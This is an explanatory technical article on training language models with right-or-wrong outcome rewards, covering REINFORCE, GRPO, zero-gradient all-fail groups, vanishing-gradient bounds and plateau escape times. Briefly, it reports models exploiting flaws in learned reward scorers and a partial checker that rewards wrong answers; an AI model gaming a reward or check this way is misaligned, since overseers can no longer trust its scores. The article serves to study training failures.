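# Zero gradients and spurious local optima when language models are trained on outcome rewards alone

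## How does a language model learn from right-or-wrong marks?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model answers each problem several times, the program marks each answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the right answers more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming. According to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the first models to succeed with it were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

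The method works only if the model already gets some answers right. If every answer it gives to a problem is wrong, all the marks are the same and there is no right answer to make more likely, so a model confident in a wrong answer may keep giving it. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, call such a state a spurious local optimum. Explaining how it could arise requires the update rule, which involves some probability and a little calculus.

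### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. An exponential is always positive, so every token has a probability above zero, though most of these probabilities are negligible.

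To produce an answer, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

So a language model is also a probability distribution over complete answers. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and one complete answer drawn from it during training is a rollout. A rollout includes all the working before the final answer, so it can be long. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout, and later 65,536.

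The entropy of a policy, $H = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, measures how spread out its probability is across answers. It is zero when a single answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. Eight rollouts from a low-entropy policy will be nearly identical.

The starting model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, has been trained on a large body of text and often by supervised fine-tuning as well. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) trains a research agent with a typical loss, the sum of $-\log \pi_\theta$ over the tokens of the given answer, excluding the prompt tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

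### The marks

An outcome reward scores only the final result of a rollout. In the simplest case, $R(y) = 1$ if the final answer is correct and $R(y) = 0$ otherwise. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes out its addition and puts its final number in a box. A short program extracts that number, and the reward is 1 if it is 77. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's function on inputs with known outputs. Often, all tests must pass.

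Let $p$ be the chance that one rollout on a given prompt is correct. With rewards of 1 and 0 the average reward is the same number:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y R(y)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = p$$

Raising the expected reward is therefore the same as raising the success probability $p$. A training run uses many prompts, so its full objective is the average of $p$ over a distribution of problems, as in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025).

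Two related measures, pass@k and coverage, are common in this literature. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct, which for independent rollouts on one prompt equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with $p = 0.05$ has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. Coverage is the total probability that the model gives to correct answers before any reinforcement.

Right-or-wrong marks are a crude signal, but they are appealing mostly because they replace the usual alternative, a reward model, which is a second neural network that learns to predict how good an answer is. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, contrasts this learned judge with a program. A program needs no training, and the model cannot sway it with persuasive wording. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) credits the strong results of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in reasoning and coding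 to rewards that are reliable and that the policy cannot directly manipulate. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit the flaws of such scorers in large runs, and because retraining the scorers takes a lot of computing power. They rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

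However, a checker that tests only part of an answer can reward wrong answers. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table and write out the resulting 12-digit string. The checker tested only the last pair, so a string with the right last pair earned the same reward as a correct one, even if every other pair was wrong.

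Outcome rewards also give a single mark to thousands of tokens, so the good and bad steps in an answer get the same score. Some researchers therefore prefer process rewards, which score the intermediate steps.

### From marks to an update

Training needs to know which way to change $\theta$ so that $p$ goes up. That direction is the gradient of $J$, written $\nabla_\theta J$. The reward of a given answer does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient acts on the probabilities alone:

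$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible answers. The way out is a piece of school calculus. The derivative of $\log f$ is the derivative of $f$ divided by $f$, so $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Putting that in gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

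The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the model, so we can estimate it by sampling. REINFORCE (Ronald Williams, 1992), the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, draws some rollouts, multiplies each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, takes the mean, and moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction of that mean. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents the later algorithms as a series of repairs to this expression.

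For example, suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the model can answer with one of three tokens: Sydney with probability 0.70, Melbourne with 0.25 and Canberra with 0.05. With a softmax, the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability is 1 minus its probability with respect to its own score, and the negative of each other token's probability with respect to that token's score. If the model samples Canberra, the reward is 1, and the update raises Canberra's score in proportion to 0.95 and lowers Sydney's and Melbourne's in proportion to 0.70 and 0.25. If it samples Sydney, the reward is 0, which makes the update zero and leaves the scores unchanged.

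Only sampled answers can be reinforced, because the update has one term for each sampled rollout. The model may give Canberra a probability of 5%, but until it samples Canberra, the update has no term that favors it. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the right answer comes from outside the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both methods with a single formula that adds up weighted gradients of log-probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning gives every answer in a human-selected dataset a weight of 1, while reinforcement learning weights the model's own answers according to their rewards.

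Prompts are less separate in a real network than in the toy example, because the answers to all of them depend on the same parameters. Reinforcing a correct answer to one problem can make correct answers to another more likely, and Lambert notes that the gains carry over to questions outside the training set. But this help is indirect, and nothing in the update directs it toward the problems where the model needs it.

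### Baselines and advantages

Plain REINFORCE is noisy. On an easy prompt with $p = 0.9$, nine rollouts in ten receive a reward of 1, and each pushes the model towards its own wording. The rare, informative mistake receives 0 and has no effect. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward reduces this noise. The resulting weight, $R(y) - b$, is called the rollout's advantage. With $b = 0.9$, a correct answer has an advantage of +0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, so a mistake now has nine times the weight of a correct answer in magnitude.

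Subtracting a baseline $b$ does not bias the gradient if $b$ does not depend on the rollout being scored. Shen and colleagues include a short proof. The extra term is $b$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which equals $\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is 0.

With a baseline, wrong answers also move the model, though not always towards the right answer. In the capital of Australia example, with a baseline of 0.05, a rollout of Sydney has an advantage of −0.05. This changes the three scores in proportion to −0.015 for Sydney, +0.0125 for Melbourne and +0.0025 for Canberra. Most of what Sydney loses goes to Melbourne, the other wrong answer, because it was more likely than Canberra.

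### PPO and GRPO

For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes several update steps on the same batch of rollouts. It gives no further credit for changing a token's probability once that probability has moved more than a set fraction from its old value. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict future reward at each token.

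The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it costs a great deal of memory, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* therefore replaced it with something much simpler, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the software draws a group of $G$ rollouts and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

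$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of the rollout gets the same advantage. (The group mean does include the rollout's own reward, which seems to break the condition on baselines. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this only shrinks the centred reward by a constant factor of $(G-1)/G$.)

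The advantages then enter an objective that keeps PPO's clipping. In the compact form that *DeepSeek-R1* uses, it is the average over prompts and groups of

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. On the first step after sampling, the two models are identical, so $\rho_i = 1$ and the clipping has no effect. Ignoring the last term, the gradient is then the REINFORCE gradient with $A_i$ in place of the reward.

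The last term, the KL penalty, grows as the model drifts away from a frozen reference model, usually the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* to 0.001, and Lambert reports that many reasoning runs now omit the penalty.

### One group of eight

According to Bay and Yearick, groups conventionally have 8 or 16 rollouts. If the third and seventh rollouts in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{12}/8 \approx 0.433$.

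| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus mean | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO advantage | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Every token of the two correct rollouts has a weight of +1.73, and every token of the six wrong ones has a weight of −0.58. The eight advantages always add up to zero. Some developers leave out the division and use the values in the middle row, as the MiniCPM RL Team did in a run with eight rollouts per prompt on a model of 2 billion parameters. This choice changes the relative weight of hard and easy prompts, but not which rollouts become more likely and which become less likely.

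If all eight rollouts are wrong, they form an all-fail group, which happens more often the smaller $p$ is. All eight rewards are 0 and so is their mean, so each reward minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*.

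| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

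## When is the learning signal zero, and when is it only small?

A group of rollouts that all fail gives a zero update even on a problem that the model could solve. The probability $p$ of a correct answer is never exactly zero under a softmax, so a large enough sample would contain one. The expected gradient, $\nabla_\theta p$, is the average over unlimited rollouts, and it can be nonzero even when the update computed from a few rollouts is exactly zero. Sampling more rollouts makes a zero update less likely. But the expected gradient can itself be tiny, and in that case more rollouts only make the estimate of it more accurate.

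### Groups in which every rollout gets the same mark

If rollouts are independent, all $G$ of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all are correct with probability $p^G$. GRPO learns from the remaining groups, which contain both right and wrong answers:

$$P(\text{mixed group}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For small $p$ this is close to $Gp$, as Xia and colleagues note. The table shows how often a group fails completely.

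| Success probability $p$ | All-fail groups, $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The model that answers Canberra 5% of the time never gives that answer in about two-thirds of its groups of eight. When the probability of a correct answer is $p = 0.001$, a group needs 693 rollouts for an even chance of containing at least one. Using larger groups at this success rate doesn't reduce the total number of rollouts needed to get a mixed group, which has both correct and incorrect answers. That takes about 1,000 rollouts on average, whether they are drawn in groups of 8 or 64.

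The average success rate over a training set underestimates how many groups are uniform. Suppose the model nearly always solves half of the problems and almost never solves the other half. The average is 0.5, for which the formula gives 12.5% uniform groups when $G=4$, but almost every group is uniform. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that the error always goes in this direction. The chance of a uniform group is a convex function of $p$, so by Jensen's inequality its average over problems is at least its value at the average $p$. For a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with groups of two, they measured 90% uniform groups, while the average success rate predicted 56%.

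All-correct groups waste computation too, but usually there is little left to learn from them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an exception in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Their model answers, receives a written critique and answers again. They use the revised answers to train the model's first attempts. If the critiques work so well that every revision is correct, the average reward of the revisions is 1, and using that average as the baseline makes every advantage 0. The model then gets no signal from the correct revisions, even though its first attempts may still be poor. Song and colleagues avoid this by using the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline.

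Whether the signal is exactly zero depends on the baseline. Plain REINFORCE also gives zero when every rollout in a group fails, but it reinforces the answers when every rollout is correct. PPO's value model rarely predicts exactly 0. If it predicts 0.02 and the rollout fails, the advantage is about −0.02 and the update makes that answer less likely. The lost probability may go mostly to another wrong answer, as in the Sydney and Melbourne example.

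A mixed group can be useful without being evenly split, but an even split gives the most pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A group of $G$ answers with $k$ correct contains $k(G-k)$ such pairs. With eight answers, that is 16 pairs if four are correct, 7 if one is correct, and none if all fail. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) lists several such measures of signal, including the chance of a mixed group and the entropy of the reward, and all of them peak at a pass rate of $p=0.5$. By these measures, the most informative problems during training are those the model solves half the time.

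### What still moves the model

A zero advantage removes only the part of the update that comes from rewards. Many training objectives also include a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which favors spreading probability over more answers. Neither term depends on whether an answer is correct, so both still apply when every answer in a group fails. Other prompts in the batch also change the parameters, so the model can keep changing while it is stuck on one problem.

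Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trained language-model agents and measured the gradient from rewards separately from the gradient from the KL and entropy terms. They sorted prompts into six equal buckets by how much the rewards varied between rollouts. The reward gradient grew steadily from the lowest bucket to the highest, while the other gradient was about the same in all six. On prompts with almost no variation in reward, the KL and entropy terms dominated the update. The researchers think this explains a failure they saw repeatedly, in which the agents' reasoning still varied between samples but depended less and less on the prompt. Entropy does not reveal this failure because it measures only how much the samples for one prompt differ.

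### How fast the expected gradient shrinks

Suppose now that the training algorithm knows $\nabla_\theta p$ exactly instead of estimating it from samples. In the example about the capital of Australia, the derivative of $p$ with respect to Canberra's score is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.0475 when Canberra has a probability of 5%, and 0.000999 when it has a probability of 0.1%. At 0.1%, the model would still move in the right direction, but about 50 times more slowly than at 5%.

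The same factor appears for whole answers. Let $g_1$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over correct answers, and $g_0$ the average over wrong ones. Then

$$\nabla_\theta p = p(1-p)\,(g_1 - g_0)$$

The update points along $g_1-g_0$, the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, and is scaled by $p(1-p)$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so its scaling factor is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) derives this form and concludes that the gradient's norm is at most $2BT\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $B$ is the largest possible gradient norm of a single token's log-probability.

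The square-root factor makes GRPO look better on hard problems than it is, because its derivation uses the true mean and standard deviation, which cannot be measured reliably from a group of eight answers. When $Gp$ is much smaller than 1, nearly every mixed group has exactly one correct answer. That answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, and the probability of such a group is about $Gp$. The average factor is therefore about $p\sqrt{G-1}$, which is again proportional to $p$. For $G=8$ and $p=0.001$ it is 0.0026, about a twelfth of the 0.032 given by the square root.

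On a very hard problem, few groups contain both correct and wrong answers, but the learning signal from those groups is still large. In a group of eight with one success, the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. GRPO therefore makes no update on such a problem almost every time and occasionally makes a large one.

### A quieter estimate that is less reliable

The noise in the sampled gradient also changes with $p$. Take plain REINFORCE with one rollout and look at Canberra's score again. The estimate is $1-p$ if the model samples Canberra, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $p(1-p)$ and its variance is $p(1-p)^3$, so

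$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}^2} = \frac{p(1-p)^3}{p^2(1-p)^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

| $p$ | Mean | Variance | Variance divided by squared mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.105 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0429 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0097 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.000997 | 999 |

As $p$ falls, the variance of the gradient estimate falls because most estimates are zero, but the square of the mean falls faster, so the ratio of variance to squared mean rises. Averaging $N$ rollouts divides this ratio by $N$. At $p=0.001$, it takes about 1,000 rollouts for the typical error to be as small as the gradient, and about 100,000 for it to be a tenth of the gradient. Subtracting a baseline barely helps, since the average reward is already close to 0. Song and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient from rewards alone is at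 most about $\sqrt{p}$.

In a training log, this state can look like success because the gradients are small and steady, as they would be if the model had already learned the problem.

### A bound on the gradient

The standard theoretical result on small expected gradients is older than RLVR. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for any reward between −1 and 1, and any prompt $x$,

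$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma(x;\theta)\, \big(\text{STD}[r]\big)^{2/3}$$

$V$ is the expected reward on the prompt, which equals $p$ when answers are marked right or wrong. $L$ is the length of the output in tokens. The factor $\gamma$ is the most that a small change in the network's parameters can change the token scores, relative to the size of that change, at any point in any possible answer. $\text{STD}[r]$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. If nearly all of the model's likely answers earn the same reward, the standard deviation is close to zero, and so is the gradient.

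The proof splits the answers by whether their reward is more than a threshold $c$ from the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the answers beyond this threshold have total probability at most $\text{STD}^2/c^2$, so they add at most $4L\gamma\,\text{STD}^2/c^2$ to the gradient, however far their rewards are from the average. The remaining answers have rewards within $c$ of the average, so the choice of next token changes their expected reward by at most $2c$, and they add at most $2L\gamma c$ to the gradient. Setting $c=\text{STD}^{2/3}$ makes the two bounds $4L\gamma\,\text{STD}^{2/3}$ and $2L\gamma\,\text{STD}^{2/3}$.

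With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the last factor becomes $(p(1-p))^{1/3}$. It is 0.63 at $p=0.5$, 0.10 at $p=0.001$ and 0.01 at $p=10^{-6}$. This bound is loose, and Wang and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to obtain one proportional to the standard deviation itself, which is 0.032 at $p=0.001$. A simpler argument also works for these rewards. The gradient of any single answer's log-probability is at most $2L\gamma$, and the correct answers have a total probability of $p$, so the gradient of $p$ is at most $2L\gamma p$. Because $L$ can be in the tens of thousands, none of these bounds can be used to predict the size of a gradient in a real run, but they do show that the gradient must go to zero as $p$ does, and how quickly.

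The theorem applies whatever the expected reward is and however confident the model is. A model that spreads its probability over a thousand wrong answers has high entropy, but its rewards have no variance, so its gradient is still close to zero. PPO has the same problem. Razin and colleagues show that its gradient equals the ordinary gradient at the start of each round of updates and stays near it while the policy has changed little. They prove a similar result for PPO with a KL penalty.

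Supervised fine-tuning does not have this problem, because the logarithm in its loss divides the gradient by the answer's probability, which cancels the small factor. In the capital of Australia example, the push on Canberra's score is $1-p$ instead of $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.001$, that is 0.999 instead of 0.000999.

Razin and colleagues bound the training time in a simple case, a linear classifier with orthogonal inputs, a very small learning rate, and wrong labels that all start out equally likely. To make the correct label the most likely one, reinforcement learning needs a time of at least the order of $1/\text{STD}^2$, while supervised fine-tuning needs at most the order of $\ln(1/\text{STD})$, where STD is the initial standard deviation of the reward. The rewards are 1 and −1, so $\text{STD}^2 = 4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the initial probability of the correct label. Ignoring constants, the two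 times are about 250 and 2.8 at $p=0.001$, and 250,000 and 6.2 at $p=10^{-6}$.

### The experiments of 2023

Razin and colleagues then looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks for reinforcement learning. Using PPO and two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, they trained on seven of its datasets. For six datasets, the reward measured how closely the output overlapped with a reference text. For IMDB, a set of film reviews, it was a classifier's sentiment score. Neither kind of reward marks an output as right or wrong. The table gives the average reward on the training data over five runs.

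| Dataset | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| IWSLT 2017 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| DailyDialog | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

Reinforcement learning produced no improvement on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage. The researchers sampled ten outputs for each of 5,000 training inputs. For many inputs in NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen, the average reward was low and the rewards barely varied. This happened because the models had learned to continue text, so they often continued the passage instead of answering the question, and all the continuations scored about equally badly.

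Reinforcement learning tended to change rewards least on inputs where the reward initially varied little. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of an input's reward and the change in its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. On IMDB, it was 0.72 for both methods, because most inputs with little variation already had high rewards.

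Supervised fine-tuning has the advantage of seeing reference answers, and the correlations might also have arisen because the expected gradient was adequate but PPO failed to estimate it from so few samples. To test this, Razin and colleagues built tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They used two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10, and a dataset of sentence pairs, STS-B, each with its own small neural network.

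In the first phase of training, every example had several acceptable labels, five for the images and three for the sentences, and the network learned to spread its probability evenly over them. In the second phase, only one label was correct. It earned a reward of 1, and all others earned −1. For 90% of the examples, the correct label was one of the earlier ones. For the other 10%, it was a label the network had learned not to give, so the reward on those examples hardly varied.

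Poor sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on that 10% even with exact gradients and 5,000 passes through the data. It had no trouble with the rest, and supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum on both. Giving wrong labels a reward of 0.5, so that the network started with a fairly high expected reward, did not change the result.

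### Why Adam does not fix it

These experiments used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update according to the size of its recent gradients. Adam doesn't enlarge one prompt's small gradient relative to the others, because it rescales only their sum over the batch. If one prompt contributes a gradient of size 1 and another 0.001, the second contribution is still a thousand times smaller than the first after rescaling. Raising the learning rate doesn't change this ratio either. If every prompt in the batch had a tiny gradient, Adam would enlarge the sum, but it would also enlarge the sampling noise.

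Adam helped somewhat. When Razin and colleagues repeated the exact-gradient experiments with plain gradient descent, reinforcement learning did even worse on the difficult examples. In theory, natural policy gradient would correct the problem, because it accounts for how parameter changes affect the model's probabilities. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, which is impractical for a language model.

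### What helped on NarrativeQA

The 2023 study also tested the usual remedies of raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature (which flattens the distribution over tokens), and adding an entropy bonus. It compared these with a supervised warm start, which is fine-tuning on reference answers before reinforcement learning. The table shows training rewards on NarrativeQA, averaged over three runs.

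| Setting | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Temperature 1.5, 2 or 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus with weight 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| Supervised warm start, then default | 0.537 |

None of the nine changed settings beat the default, and the same was true on ToTTo and CommonGen. A warm start raised the reward from 0.095 to 0.342 on ToTTo and from 0.164 to 0.265 on CommonGen. Razin and colleagues had expected raising temperature or entropy to fail. Both can make the gradient larger, but there are so many possible texts that pushing the model toward variety is unlikely to lead it to good answers.

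A warm start needs reference answers, which are expensive, but very few were enough. After a warm start with 1% of the inputs and 40% of the usual supervised training steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full warm start. The short warm start left the model noticeably worse than the full one did, but reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap. This suggests that a warm start helps mainly by getting the model to produce some answers that earn more reward than others, and that it doesn't have to teach the whole task.

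### Later evidence

GPT-2 and T5-base are tiny by current standards, and overlap scores are graded rather than right-or-wrong. In the 2025 follow-up, Razin and colleagues trained language models of up to 3 billion parameters with learned reward models of up to 8 billion, though these rewards were graded too. They also proved that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives are small as well, so the gradient cannot grow quickly and training must take at least a certain amount of time. In one set of runs, the reward variance under the starting model had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in training reward after one pass through the data, though this rests on only a handful of reward models. One of them ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them all similar scores, and the language model trained with it improved more slowly than those trained with less accurate reward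 models.

Wang and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly by sorting prompts into four quarters by reward variance and training a separate model on each. Performance fell steadily from the quarter with the most variance to the quarter with the least. Dropping low-variance prompts during ordinary training also raised the average score over four tasks for each of nine combinations of algorithm and text-only model, with models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The benefit was much less consistent on the two tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, where the changes ranged from −3.0 to +10.9 percentage points on FrozenLake, a navigation game, and from −1.2 to +2.2 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Variance can also come from luck, and choosing prompts by variance stopped helping when the researchers made the moves in FrozenLake mostly random.

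Mahrooghi and colleagues trained five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on math problems graded right or wrong, prioritizing those for which a small helper network predicted a high standard deviation of rewards. On a dataset of over 3 million problems, all five ended 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than under ordinary GRPO. This fits the theory but doesn't separate the two causes, since problems with a middling $p$ have both larger expected gradients and fewer uniform groups.

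Nie and colleagues varied only the group size when training a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 200 training steps, GRPO raised the model's accuracy from 25.5% to 28.4% with groups of four and to 81.7% with groups of eight. The formula for mixed groups predicts that larger groups will do better, but the size of the difference is surprising. Doubling the size of a small group at most roughly doubles the share of mixed groups, and in a logged run with groups of four, about three groups in ten were already mixed. Early gains may have compounded, with each newly solved problem making others easier, or having more rollouts per problem may have helped by reducing noise. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

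## Is a confidently wrong model at a local optimum?

A local optimum is a setting of the parameters from which no small change raises the expected reward. If a confidently wrong model were at one, gradient training could not improve it, even with the exact gradient. If the model is only in a region where the expected reward is nearly flat, training can in principle improve it, and what matters is how long that takes.

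### The theorem and its proof

Li and Ng argue for a local optimum in their Theorem 4.3, using a policy that always gives the same wrong answer. Its expected reward $J$ is 0, and so is the gradient, because the only answer it gives receives no reward. Gradient ascent that started exactly at this policy would never move.

A point with zero gradient can be a minimum as well as a maximum. With rewards of 0 and 1, no policy can have an expected reward below 0, so the confidently wrong policy is at a minimum. Moving any probability to a correct answer would raise $J$. Li and Ng concede this in their proof, describing the policy as a local minimum in the strict sense and its surroundings as a "broad, flat plateau". They call it a local optimum for a practical reason. REINFORCE learns only from successes it has sampled, and this policy never produces one.

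A language model can't reach the policy in the theorem either, because under a softmax $p$ is never exactly 0. Sampling software that discards unlikely tokens can still prevent a correct answer from being sampled during training. If every answer had its own score, raising a correct answer's score would always raise $p$. In a real network, many answers share parameters, and other kinds of stationary points may exist, but Theorem 4.3 does not prove that any do.

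A model that puts nearly all its probability on wrong answers is on a zero-reward plateau, where the gradient of expected reward is very small but not zero. This is true whether the model is confident in one wrong answer or divided among many.

### How long it takes to leave the plateau

The simplest case has two answers, a right one with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $1-p$, each with its own score. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact gradient for models of this kind. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to an answer's score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the right answer earns 1 and the wrong one 0, the average reward is $p$, so the derivative is $p(1-p)$ for the right answer and $-p(1-p)$ for the wrong one.

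Suppose the scores follow this gradient continuously, with time measured so that one unit corresponds to $1/\eta$ training steps at a small learning rate $\eta$. The gap between the two scores then grows at a rate of $2p(1-p)$. Each unit of gap raises $p$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2$$

Integrating from a starting value $p_0$ up to $\tfrac12$ gives the time that the model needs to become right half the time:

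$$T_{\text{RL}} = \frac12\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right] \approx \frac{1}{2p_0}$$

Supervised fine-tuning on the right answer raises $\log p$ instead of $p$, which removes one factor of $p$ from the speed. The equation becomes $dp/dt = 2p(1-p)^2$, and the time is

$$T_{\text{SFT}} = \frac12\left[2 - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right] \approx \frac12 \ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

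| Starting probability $p_0$ | Reinforcement learning, exact gradient | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 4.0 |
| 0.000001 | 500,013 | 7.4 |

If the model starts with a one-in-a-million probability of answering correctly, reinforcement learning takes about 500,000 units of time and supervised fine-tuning about 7. Nearly all of the 500,000 units pass before any visible improvement. Half of them go to raising the probability from one in a million to two in a million, whereas after it reaches one in a thousand, only about 500 more are needed. Someone who stopped the run after 400,000 units would see a flat curve and could easily conclude that the model had converged.

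With infinitely large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards would cut the time to about $1/\sqrt{p_0}$, or 1,000 units when $p_0$ is one in a million. With groups of eight, the average push is proportional to $p\sqrt{7}$ and the time is about 189,000 units, which improves on 500,000 only by a constant factor.

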